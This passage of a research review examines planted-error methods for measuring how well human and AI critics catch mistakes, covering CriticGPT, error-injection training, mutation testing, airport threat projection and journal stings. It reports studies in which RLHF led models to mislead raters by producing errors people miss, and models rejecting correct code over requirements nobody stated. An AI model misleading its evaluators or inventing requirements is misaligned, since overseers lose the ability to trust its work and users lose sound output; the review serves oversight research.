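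The shift also varied between models. With the most elaborate trace, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Qwen's average confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

Labelling each review with its restaurant lowered Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. In about 60% of false alarms without labels, overseers said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, a reason they never gave when reviews were labelled. Even with labels, false alarms rose with more detailed traces in the three non-Claude models.

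Chen and colleagues calculate that in 1,000 unlabelled cases, half of them flawed, a detailed trace would prevent 7 misses and add 105 false alarms. The lower criterion would therefore be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

#### Recommendations and word puzzles

Benk and Miller showed people 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation (with or without extra help), and others had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

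Recommendations lowered the criterion, c, by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with an explanation. The exploration tools alone had no significant effect on c. People's prior knowledge of the task predicted their sensitivity but not their criterion, so expertise did not prevent the shift.

The finding on d' is weaker because each person completed only ten training trials and ten test trials, so small effects on sensitivity would be hard to detect. The task also differs from error-finding because participants answered "yes" to report a theme rather than a fault. Seeing a bug reported in a critique might lower a rater's criterion for reporting bugs in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

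#### Advice as something to detect

Berger and colleagues used ten datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They treated correct advice as the signal, so a false alarm meant following wrong advice, and a positive c meant reluctance to take advice rather than reluctance to report an error.

When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Using these rates as H and F gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were poor at recognising good advice and usually kept their own answer. The experts in *EduPanel* also usually kept their own ratings after seeing the AI's, revising 17% when the AI was right and 21% when its rating contained a planted error.

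Berger and colleagues propose having the person and the AI answer independently, with a second person breaking any tie without seeing the AI's answer. This improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over giving people the AI's advice. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, for a d' of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. Sensitivity is almost the same as for people taking advice, so most of the benefit seems to come from siding with the AI more often. That helped because the AI was right in most disagreements, and it would reduce accuracy if the AI were usually wrong.

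### Who decides that a complaint is trivial?

In the CriticGPT study, contractors decided what counted as a nitpick, and in CR-Bench, a language model classified comments as useful or not. In both cases, the grading was not done by someone who had to work with the code afterwards. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook may not be worth mentioning. The same typo in instructions that thousands of customers follow could be worth fixing. Graders therefore need to know what the work is for, and study designers should state this on the rating form.

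Users could decide instead, but they do not simply want fewer comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 39% of developers said that AI reviewers made too many comments and 53% said that the comments were too wordy or complex. The most common complaint, from 54%, was that comments were incomplete at least half the time.

When a reviewer has to accept or reject the whole output, a nitpick can turn into a false alarm. A fair comment about style, for example, can become a mistake if it is the reason for rejecting code that does what the user asked. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if code met its requirements. On one set of programming problems, asking GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to explain its verdicts reduced the buggy solutions it accepted from 19 to 0. But the correct solutions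 it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more for each buggy one it stopped accepting. Models' reasons for rejecting correct code included complaints about style and speed, and requirements that nobody had stated.

### True findings that nobody planted

In CR-Bench, 96.4% of the single-shot GPT-5.2 reviewer's comments did not name the known bug, but Sonnet 4.5 classed only 16.4% as noise. Even if that second figure is far too low, counting every comment that did not name the bug as false would greatly exaggerate the reviewer's error rate. Trębacz and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their reviewer on known issues, because the test could not show whether the reviewer's new findings were correct.

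Some of the false alarms that Chen and colleagues counted may also have had a basis. With labelled reviews, the overseers cited genuine negative evidence in almost half of their rejections of sound recommendations. The researchers consider these rejections mistaken because the restaurant met every stated requirement. But a single false-alarm rate does not distinguish complaints based on real bad reviews from invented complaints.

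Checking unmatched complaints takes time and skill. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the OpenAI reviewer, Trębacz says that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found that it was right only after investigating for an hour. A grader with a few minutes per comment would probably have recorded those comments as false alarms.

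These mistakes matter more if the scores are used for training. A critic penalised for every unmatched complaint would learn to report only the kinds of error that people plant and to ignore other real faults. Researchers can avoid this by checking complaints before calling them false, as Saunders and colleagues and Zubeldia and colleagues did. If some complaints cannot be settled, researchers can report a range. For example, if 100 complaints about clean copies include 50 true ones, 20 false ones and 30 that nobody can resolve, the share of false complaints is between 20% and 50%.

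## Comparisons of planted errors with the errors models make

A critic trained on planted errors may learn to ignore kinds of errors that nobody planted, and a rater who catches most planted errors may still miss most of the errors models make. The seriousness of these risks depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the models' own. Few studies have compared the two directly, and they measured different kinds of resemblance.

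### What it means to resemble a natural error

A planted set can match a model's natural output in the kinds and proportions of errors it contains, in how hard it is for evaluators, and in how it ranks them. A set that matches in one of these ways may not match in the others.

Suppose half of a model's natural errors are slips, such as a wrong loop bound, and half are misreadings of the user's request. Critic A catches 50% of the slips and 70% of the misreadings, and critic B catches 60% and 40%. Two planted sets might then give these invented results:

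| Set of errors | Critic A | Critic B | Same kinds? | Same average difficulty? | Same ranking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural errors | 60% | 50% | | | |
| Both kinds in equal numbers, all blatant | 90% | 80% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slips only | 50% | 60% | No | Yes | No |

A developer who relied on the blatant set would choose the better critic but greatly overestimate how reliable both critics are. With the slips-only set, the developer would choose the worse critic, even though the set's average difficulty is exactly right.

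The test that matters depends on how the planted errors will be used. For a developer choosing between critics, planted errors only have to rank the critics correctly. For the error-seeding estimate of undiscovered errors, they have to be as hard to find as the errors models make. For training a critic, they have to include the kinds of errors models make, because the critic gets no practice at finding kinds that are missing from its training data.

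### Inserted and detected bugs in the CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues compared the bugs their contractors inserted with natural ones, which they call "Human Detected Bugs". These came from cases in ChatGPT's ordinary training pipeline where a rater had given the code a low score and described a clear fault.

The inserted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's own errors and harder for people to catch. But the study measured difficulty by how often human critiques covered every serious problem in the code, which may exaggerate the gap. Code with an inserted bug can also contain ChatGPT's own errors, and contractors could insert more than one bug, so a critique may have had more to cover.

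#### Why detected bugs look easy

A rater had already caught each of the detected bugs, so they are probably easier to catch than natural bugs in general. For example, suppose 50 of 100 natural bugs are visible and 50 are hidden, and any rater catches 80% of the visible ones and 10% of the hidden ones, or 45% overall. The first rater finds 40 visible bugs and 5 hidden ones. A second rater would catch about 72% of those 45 bugs, but only 23% of the 55 that the first rater missed.

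Suppose raters catch 55% of a set of planted bugs, 45% of all natural bugs, and 72% of the natural bugs that a first rater detected. The planted bugs are easier to catch than the average natural bug, and much easier than the natural bugs the first rater missed. Comparing them only with the detected bugs would make them look hard.

The CriticGPT comparison therefore shows that inserted bugs were harder to find than the natural bugs that raters caught. It gives little evidence about natural bugs that nobody caught, which matter most for RLHF because training can reward them.

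Selection probably has the opposite effect on severity. Raters are more likely to give a low score to code with a serious bug, so the detected bugs were probably more severe than natural bugs in general. The inserted bugs were even more severe, so the gap in severity between them and typical natural bugs may be larger than the study measured.

#### What CriticGPT learned to leave out

CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, but much of what it learned carried over to detected bugs, on which it did better than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

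CriticGPT compares less favourably with the standard ChatGPT, which had much more training. Without the search that lengthens its critiques, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on detected bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They also blame its smaller training budget and greater caution about making claims.

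One of the two results measures whether a critique names a particular bug, and the other measures whether it covers every serious problem. Together, they still suggest that a planted set can rank critics fairly until one of them trains on similar errors. After that, the set favours that critic, and only natural errors can show what it has stopped reporting.

### Training a model on imitations of its own errors

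CriticGPT's inserted bugs differed from natural ones in obvious ways. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a closer imitation, using errors simple enough to copy almost exactly. They wanted to teach models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute.

The researchers used three small language models and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, with every step written out. After studying the mistakes that models made when multiplying, they wrote a program to produce similar ones. For example, if a correct solution added 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252, the program might change the result to 106,252, as if the model had carried a 1 by mistake.

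The researchers trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random steps. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The researchers set up the training so that the model learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

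To check how well planted errors imitate natural ones, researchers collected 100 natural multiplication mistakes from each model and had a program generate 10,000 errors for each of the same steps. For 95% to 99% of the mistakes, depending on the model, at least one generated error matched exactly.

The models learned to recognise planted errors but were much worse at recognising natural ones, which came from the version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions:

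| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models did not always correct the errors they recognised. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Training on planted errors raised accuracy by less than five points in multiplication. In sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

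Wu and colleagues conclude that covering the model's errors is not enough. They think training of this kind must either closely match the errors a model makes in context or give the model much more information about how to try a different approach. Their coverage test shows only that the program can produce a given mistake, perhaps once in 10,000 attempts, not that it does so as often as the model or at the same kinds of step. The program planted errors at random steps, many of which the model would have got right, while the model's natural errors fall on steps that are hard for it.

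The multiplication results fit this explanation. The program matched Qwen2.5's mistakes more closely than Gemma 3's, and Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell less. But Qwen2.5 was also 92% accurate at multiplication, which could account for the difference. The researchers did not measure coverage for sudoku, where the largest drop occurred.

Even with realistic training, a model may struggle to notice its own errors, because checking a step can require the same ability that has just failed. Wu and colleagues chose sudoku partly to test this, since checking a move is much easier than finding one, and the models still failed on natural errors. If this difficulty is still part of the reason, the result applies less to a person or a separate critic. Either way, planting the same types of errors that a model naturally makes is weak evidence that evaluators will catch planted and natural errors equally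 often.

### Planted and natural bugs in a programming class

For people, the largest direct comparison comes from an introductory course in the programming language C. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students working on up to five tasks each. A student described the required function in a prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the code. Before the student saw it, the code went through these steps:

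1. The platform ran the code against hidden tests.
2. If the code failed, the student saw it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug.
3. If the code passed, the platform asked the same model for five versions with a realistic bug.
4. The first version that compiled but failed the tests replaced the correct code.
5. If no version qualified, the student saw the correct code, which happened in about 7% of turns.

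The planted bugs were mostly small. One counted each negative number twice, and another swapped the row and column indices of a table. Students could then edit the code themselves or send a new prompt.

The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each of them one student's work on one task. These are the responses when the first code in a session was faulty:

| | Planted bug | Natural bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
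| Student edited the code | 68% | 45% |
| Student sent a new prompt | 31% | 52% |
| First response succeeded | 90% | 51% |
| Median size of edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |

Students had good reason to respond differently, because many natural failures began with the prompt. In one example, the task was to sort part of a list, but the student asked for code to reverse it. The model did as asked, so the student needed to fix the prompt rather than the code. In a sample of new prompts that followed a first natural failure, the most common kind (31%) corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs and type of output). Another 28% extended the description of the task.

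Planting can't easily reproduce such failures. Whoever plants an error starts from a sound answer and damages part of it, so the rest still addresses the right problem. When a model misunderstands a request, all of its code may be consistent and still be wrong. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, describe an earlier survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify, but found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases hard to diagnose. Of these three, only omitted edge cases are easy to plant by deleting a line.

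The classroom results do not show that planted bugs are easier to detect, because the students already knew that the code was broken. The course warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them a failing test with each faulty answer. The study therefore compares how people repair bugs, not how often they notice them.

The gap between 90% and 51% is hard to interpret, even as a comparison of repair. When a student responded to a planted bug with a new prompt, the researchers counted a success if the model's next answer was correct before the platform altered it. The model had just produced a correct answer, so it was likely to produce another, and 88% of these prompts succeeded. Edits give a fairer comparison, with success rates of 92% for planted bugs and 63% for natural ones.

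Natural and planted bugs also came from different mixes of tasks. Natural bugs made up 93% of first answers in the hardest task, binary addition, but only a third in the easiest. The difference in success was significant within four of the five tasks, while the preference for editing planted bugs was clear within only two. Pădurean and colleagues caution against treating the gap as a difference in difficulty, because the platform plants bugs only where the model has already succeeded.

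The same platform could measure detection if it hid the test results, sometimes left correct code unchanged, and asked students whether each answer was right before they ran it.

### Mutants and real faults in software testing

Software engineers have long asked whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. Engineers run their tests on each mutant and judge the tests by the share of mutants they detect.

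Mutants are much simpler than many real faults, so the method relies on the coupling effect, the idea that tests that can detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too (*Mutation Analysis*, 2022). Mutants don't have to resemble real faults, as long as the same tests catch both.

*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews the main evidence. In 2005, Andrews and colleagues compared mutants, real faults and hand-seeded faults, and concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. The hand-seeded faults were harder to detect than the real ones, much as the contractors' bugs were in the later CriticGPT study. In 2014, Just and colleagues found that tests that detect more mutants tend to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program the tests run.

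Evidence on ranking is less reassuring. Patterson and colleagues compared four methods of ordering tests to reveal faults early, and found that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults in judging those methods. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* suggests one possible reason, that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults.

Recent work still treats it as an open question in some areas whether mutants can stand in for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as valid substitutes in many settings but warns that they may overrepresent simple arithmetic and logic bugs and underrepresent faulty algorithms. For software that trains neural networks, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found no earlier systematic test of whether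 mutants resemble real faults. Real faults in such software are hard to collect, and one earlier team could reproduce only 52% of those in curated datasets.

The coupling effect may not hold for people reading code. Any test that checks the length of the result will catch both the missing `+ 1` in `moving_average` and a 50-line version that loses the last average through a complicated interaction between functions, because both results are one value short. A reader has to find the cause in the code, and someone who spots the missing `+ 1` at once may never find the fault in the longer version. Evidence that mutants are useful for evaluating tests is therefore only weak support for using simple planted errors to measure raters.

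#### Bugs that an AI agent makes by accident

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, tried to produce more realistic bugs by having an AI agent make them unintentionally. They asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to an existing program without breaking anything that already worked. If the change broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug in a set called FeatAdd. For comparison, they asked the same agent to plant bugs deliberately and called that set BugInstruct.

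They compared both with three existing collections. SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from open-source projects, R2E-Gym undoes changes that people made to real programs, and SWE-smith contains bugs that rules and models planted. The last three rows give the share of bugs that each model fixed, using the same agent software throughout:

| | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
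| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Real bugs | Human edits | Planted | Planted | Accidental |
| Average size of change (tokens) | 394 | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average number of files changed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

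FeatAdd's bugs are similar in type to the human-made bugs but harder to fix. When a language model helped sort the bugs into types, FeatAdd's mix was close to those of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. But its changes were about 11 times as large as SWE-bench Verified's, and all three models fixed far fewer of its bugs.

The rankings agree only partly. GPT-4o came last on every set, so any of them would identify the weakest model. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 12 to 13 points on the three artificial sets, but on the two sets of real bugs it led by only 5 points (R2E-Gym) and trailed by 1 (SWE-bench Verified). Claude Sonnet 4 may be at a disadvantage on FeatAdd, which consists of faults it had overlooked, but that would not explain the similar gap on SWE-smith. All these figures measure how well models fix a bug from a written report of its symptoms, so rankings for detection could differ.

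The contrast between deliberate and accidental bugs also depends on the prompt. Most BugInstruct bugs involved inconsistent stored data or objects that two parts of a program share by mistake, which are exactly the kinds Sonwane and colleagues had suggested in their instructions. They treat this narrow range as a weakness of deliberate planting, but a prompt that asked for a broader range might have produced one.

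Their training results are also ambiguous evidence that FeatAdd bugs are realistic. Adding FeatAdd bugs to a model's training raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 51.9%, while BugInstruct bugs left it unchanged. The researchers take the gain as a sign that FeatAdd bugs are closer to human-made bugs. But the same amount of extra training on R2E-Gym, which comes from human edits, raised the score only to 50.7%. If resemblance to human-made bugs were the whole explanation, R2E-Gym should have helped at least as much.

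### Errors that training has selected

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones because training can change which errors a model makes. For example, a model might start with equal numbers of visible and hidden errors, and raters might catch 80% of the visible ones and 20% of the hidden ones, which is half of all errors. If a round of training removes each kind of error at the rate raters catch it, the model keeps 20% of its visible errors and 80% of its hidden ones. Raters then catch 32% of what remains, and 24% after another round. A planted set with the original mix would still give a detection rate of 50%.

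This selection does not require the model to intend to mislead anyone. Its strength in practice is disputed, and the main evidence is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made raters approve more wrong answers. To check whether the reward was responsible, they also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. These models were correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, their explanations were often unconvincing, and raters tended to choose "unsure". Wen and colleagues infer that their other models had learned to persuade people because the reward was imperfect.

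Chandna and colleagues attribute much of that effect to missing text in the training set-up. They also object to the programming task, where the reward came from each problem's two easiest tests rather than from an imitation of a rater, so any selection there favoured errors that pass simple tests. The training also cut off some problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

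Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a response included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an online version of the critique. They argue that many companies have to shorten their training texts, and that a reward model without the source fairly imitates real raters, who often have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the model learned to mislead unintentionally.

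The defence is reasonable for raters who work without the source, but the original effect seems fragile even then. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and put the missing-text problems back, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They changed both the model and the prompting method, so they can't tell which made the difference.

The experiments therefore leave the size of the selection effect unknown. Measuring it would require raters to judge both a model's natural errors and a fixed set of planted errors, before and after training. If the detection rate fell for natural errors but not for planted ones, the planted set would have become a worse guide to how often raters catch the model's natural errors.

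### Remedies for unrealistic errors

#### Weighting by type

If planted errors have a different mix of types from natural errors, a researcher can calculate a detection rate for each type and average the rates, weighting each by that type's share of natural errors. Suppose a planted set contains 80 slips and 20 misreadings, and raters catch 60 of the slips (75%) and 6 of the misreadings (30%). The raw detection rate is 66%. If 30% of natural errors are slips and 70% are misreadings, the weighted rate is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 30%, or 43.5%.

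Weighting takes little effort, but it makes the estimate less precise when the most common natural errors are rare in the planted set. Here the margin of error grows from about 9 percentage points to 14, because the weighted estimate depends mostly on 20 misreadings. Weighting also can't account for error types that nobody planted, or correct for differences in difficulty within a type, which were a large part of the problem in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

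The weights are hard to obtain. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 samples of code from people and three AI models. The AI models were more prone to errors in assigning values to variables, while people's code had more algorithmic flaws and more faulty handling of exceptions (unexpected conditions while a program runs). Proportions taken from human bugs would therefore be wrong for AI output. But the researchers found these defects with tools that look for suspicious patterns without running the code, which can't detect that a program solves the wrong problem. Weights based on their counts would give misread tasks almost no importance. Counts based on raters' reports would have the same flaw as the detected bugs in the CriticGPT study.

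#### Errors that models write

Errors written by a model could be closer in style and content to natural output, but simply asking a model for errors may not be enough. In early trials, Wu and colleagues found that language models often announced their mistakes or made implausible ones. Training a model to plant errors might help, provided that a separate check confirms that the errors are harmful.

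Accidental errors such as those in FeatAdd avoid the problem of a model making errors on purpose, but they have other drawbacks for a detection study. The bug report for each error describes a failing test and may not identify the faulty line, so it is a poor reference description. There is also no copy of the code with the new feature but without the bug. Sonwane and colleagues add that the supply of these errors may run out as models stop breaking things when they add features, although a weaker model could still provide them.

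#### Natural failures that tests confirm

Researchers can also collect ordinary outputs and use tests to find the faulty ones, as McAleese and colleagues did with competition problems. This is the best remedy where good tests exist, because the errors are natural and no rater has to notice them first, which avoids the selection that made the detected bugs in the CriticGPT study look easy.

Tests also bias which errors are found, since they miss any fault they don't cover. This matters most if developers trained the model to pass similar tests, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones that such tests miss. A hidden set of more thorough tests reduces the problem for code, but there is no equivalent for essays and advice.

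A failing test also doesn't show where the error is. An expert can find it by making the smallest repair that passes every test. The repaired version serves as the clean copy, and the expert's explanation of the repair serves as the reference description. This gives a natural error most of the advantages of a planted one, but it takes an expert's time. It works badly for misreadings, where the smallest repair may be to rewrite the whole answer.

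Such items are expensive, so researchers could use a small number of them to calibrate a larger planted set. The same group of raters would review both kinds without knowing which was which. If raters catch 60% of planted errors and 45% of natural ones, a study would need about 170 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one independent judgement per error. Including several critics would also show whether their ranking is the same on both sets. The calibration would apply only to similar tasks and models, and researchers would have to repeat it after further training changed the model's errors.

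## Planted errors in live review work

Most reviewers in the experiments so far knew they were in a study, and many of the items they read contained errors. In ordinary review work, serious errors can be rare and nobody announces a test. Some organisations and researchers plant errors in this work to keep reviewers alert or to find out how much they miss.

### False weapons in airport scans

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of baggage for guns, knives and bombs. They almost never see a real one, so they get little practice and their employers can't tell how many they would miss. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, a system that merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns at once that the weapon was a projection. The system logs every response, and a screener's hit rate is the share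 of projected weapons that they flag.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier figures of about 80% and 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Airports could check fairly easily whether a screener gets a high hit rate by flagging too many bags. Almost no bag contains a real weapon, so the share of ordinary bags that a screener flags as containing one is close to the screener's false-alarm rate.

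Unrealistic projections are harder to deal with. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the airport's machines. In 24% of images, the weapon was badly placed or aligned, for example seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% of images had at least one of these faults. These faults were far more common when the system projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

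Screeners who notice such a fault can catch the projection without recognising the weapon. If they caught every unrealistic image, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean about 82% on the realistic ones (0.54 / 0.66). Faulty images therefore can't account for most of the hits, but a six-point difference could determine whether a screener near the minimum hit rate has to retrain.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, which is hard to reconcile with hit rates of 80% to 90%. The tests behind these figures may not be comparable. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) say in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that performance data from threat image projection are classified, so outsiders can't easily check.

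### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% of images did.

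The effect also appears among experts in their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted scan. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory.

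A mobile game about baggage screening provided data on even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports how often players found each kind of illegal item.

| | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% (in half the images) | 30% (in 1% of images) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% (in half the scans) | 30% (in about 1% of scans) |
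| Baggage game | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing under 0.15% of the time) |

The rare items in the game were different from the common ones, so some may have been harder to recognise. The radiologists read the same scans twice, but the setting changed along with the prevalence, and a dedicated three-hour session may have helped them concentrate. At least some of the missed cancers were plainly visible, since all six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 that radiologists missed in the clinic.

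The radiologists flagged 20% of healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a criterion (c) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists required more evidence to report a cancer when cancers were rare. Sensitivity (d') was also lower in the clinic (1.37 compared with 1.79), but that difference could be due to chance because there were only 50 cancers.

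*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same shift in criterion across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The standardised difference was 1.8, which is very large, while d' did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to find bigger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

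People's ability to detect targets can change even when d' stays constant. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that evidence from bags with weapons varies nearly twice as much as evidence from harmless bags. With this difference in spread, d' rises when people become stricter, even if their ability is unchanged. So if people become stricter as targets become rare and d' stays level, their ability may have dropped. One possible cause is lapses of attention, to which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for common or rare targets.

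#### Test sets in which half the outputs are flawed

Planted-error studies that make half the outputs flawed may overstate how many errors raters would catch in ordinary work. The invented raters caught 40% of errors and objected to 10% of clean copies in such a set. If their criterion rose by 0.44, as the radiologists' did, and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would catch only 24% of errors and object to 4% of clean copies. Their objections would be correct slightly more often.

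Raters of AI outputs may not shift this much. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when the gap in prevalence was larger, and most of the studies they pooled made targets appear only 2% to 5% of the time. Few tested a low prevalence above 10%. If a fifth of a model's answers contain a serious error, the shift could be modest. The studies also all involved visual search, and reading code or prose may work differently.

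The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but raters often don't find out which of their judgements were wrong. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce. So a rater who rarely sees a serious error might start to treat nitpicks as serious.

Researchers could measure the shift by giving one group of raters a set with a realistic prevalence of errors, but those raters would have to review many more outputs. At 5% prevalence, a set with 100 planted errors needs 2,000 outputs, compared with 200 if half the outputs are flawed.

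### Hidden test questions for paid raters

Companies that pay people to label data can look for careless workers by hiding test questions, also called golden questions, among the ordinary items. The company compares each worker's responses to these questions with the known answers.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an automatic way to choose golden questions for preference data. A reward model compares the answers in each pair, and the pairs with the most certain results become the golden questions. In an experiment with 90 workers recruited through the website Prolific, these questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones better than "instructed" questions, a common attention check that specifies which option to choose.

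A short test is enough to catch most people who click at random. Suppose a careful worker gets 95% of easy comparisons right and a random clicker gets 50%. If the company hides ten such comparisons and requires at least eight correct answers, about 99% of careful workers and 5% of random clickers will pass.

A pass is weaker evidence that someone notices subtle errors, because a reward model tends to be most confident about easy comparisons. The model can also be confident in the wrong answer. If earlier raters tended to overlook a kind of error, the model may have learned to miss it too, and a worker who notices it will fail the test. Planted errors would avoid both problems, because when workers choose between a sound answer and a damaged copy, the company knows the right choice without relying on the reward model.

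Workers have an incentive to learn which questions are tests, especially if their pay or future work depends on the results. Anyone who reads an instructed question can tell it is a test. Workers can identify a reused item by seeing it twice or comparing notes, and a question that is much easier than those around it may stand out. Planting fresh errors in current outputs would make tests harder to spot, provided the edits leave no trace.

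AI developers seem to have published little in 2025 and 2026 about hidden tests for the raters who give feedback on language models, so it is unclear how common these tests are or how often raters fail them.

### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

*Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in 2013, describes a covert test of open-access journals by the journalist John Bohannon. He wrote a program to produce hundreds of versions of one paper, each claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. The versions differed in the molecule, lichen and cancer cells, but had the same data and flaws. He submitted one version to each of 304 publishers under invented names from invented African institutions.

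According to the paper, the effect grew with the dose, but its first graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells had also received a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, and the comparison group had received none. A second experiment tested whether the molecule made radiation more effective, but its comparison group got no radiation. Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard had checked that the flaws were serious and easy to spot.

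By the time the article appeared, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60% of these decisions showed no sign of peer review. Only 36 of the 304 submissions received comments pointing out any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway.

As in the *BMJ* experiments, the verdicts are a poor measure of how well reviewers find errors. At some journals, apparently nobody read the paper, and some editors ignored reviewers who had found the flaws. A journal that rejected the paper without review may have noticed the flaws or may simply have thought the topic unsuitable, and Bohannon sent no sound version for comparison. Björn Brembs also objected that the test included no subscription journals, so it cannot show whether open-access journals are worse.

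The *Journal of Natural Pharmaceuticals* accepted the paper, and its publisher then closed the journal. Malcolm Lader, editor of another journal that accepted it, took responsibility for the mistake but said the test had damaged the trust that research depends on.

### Flawed patches sent to Linux maintainers

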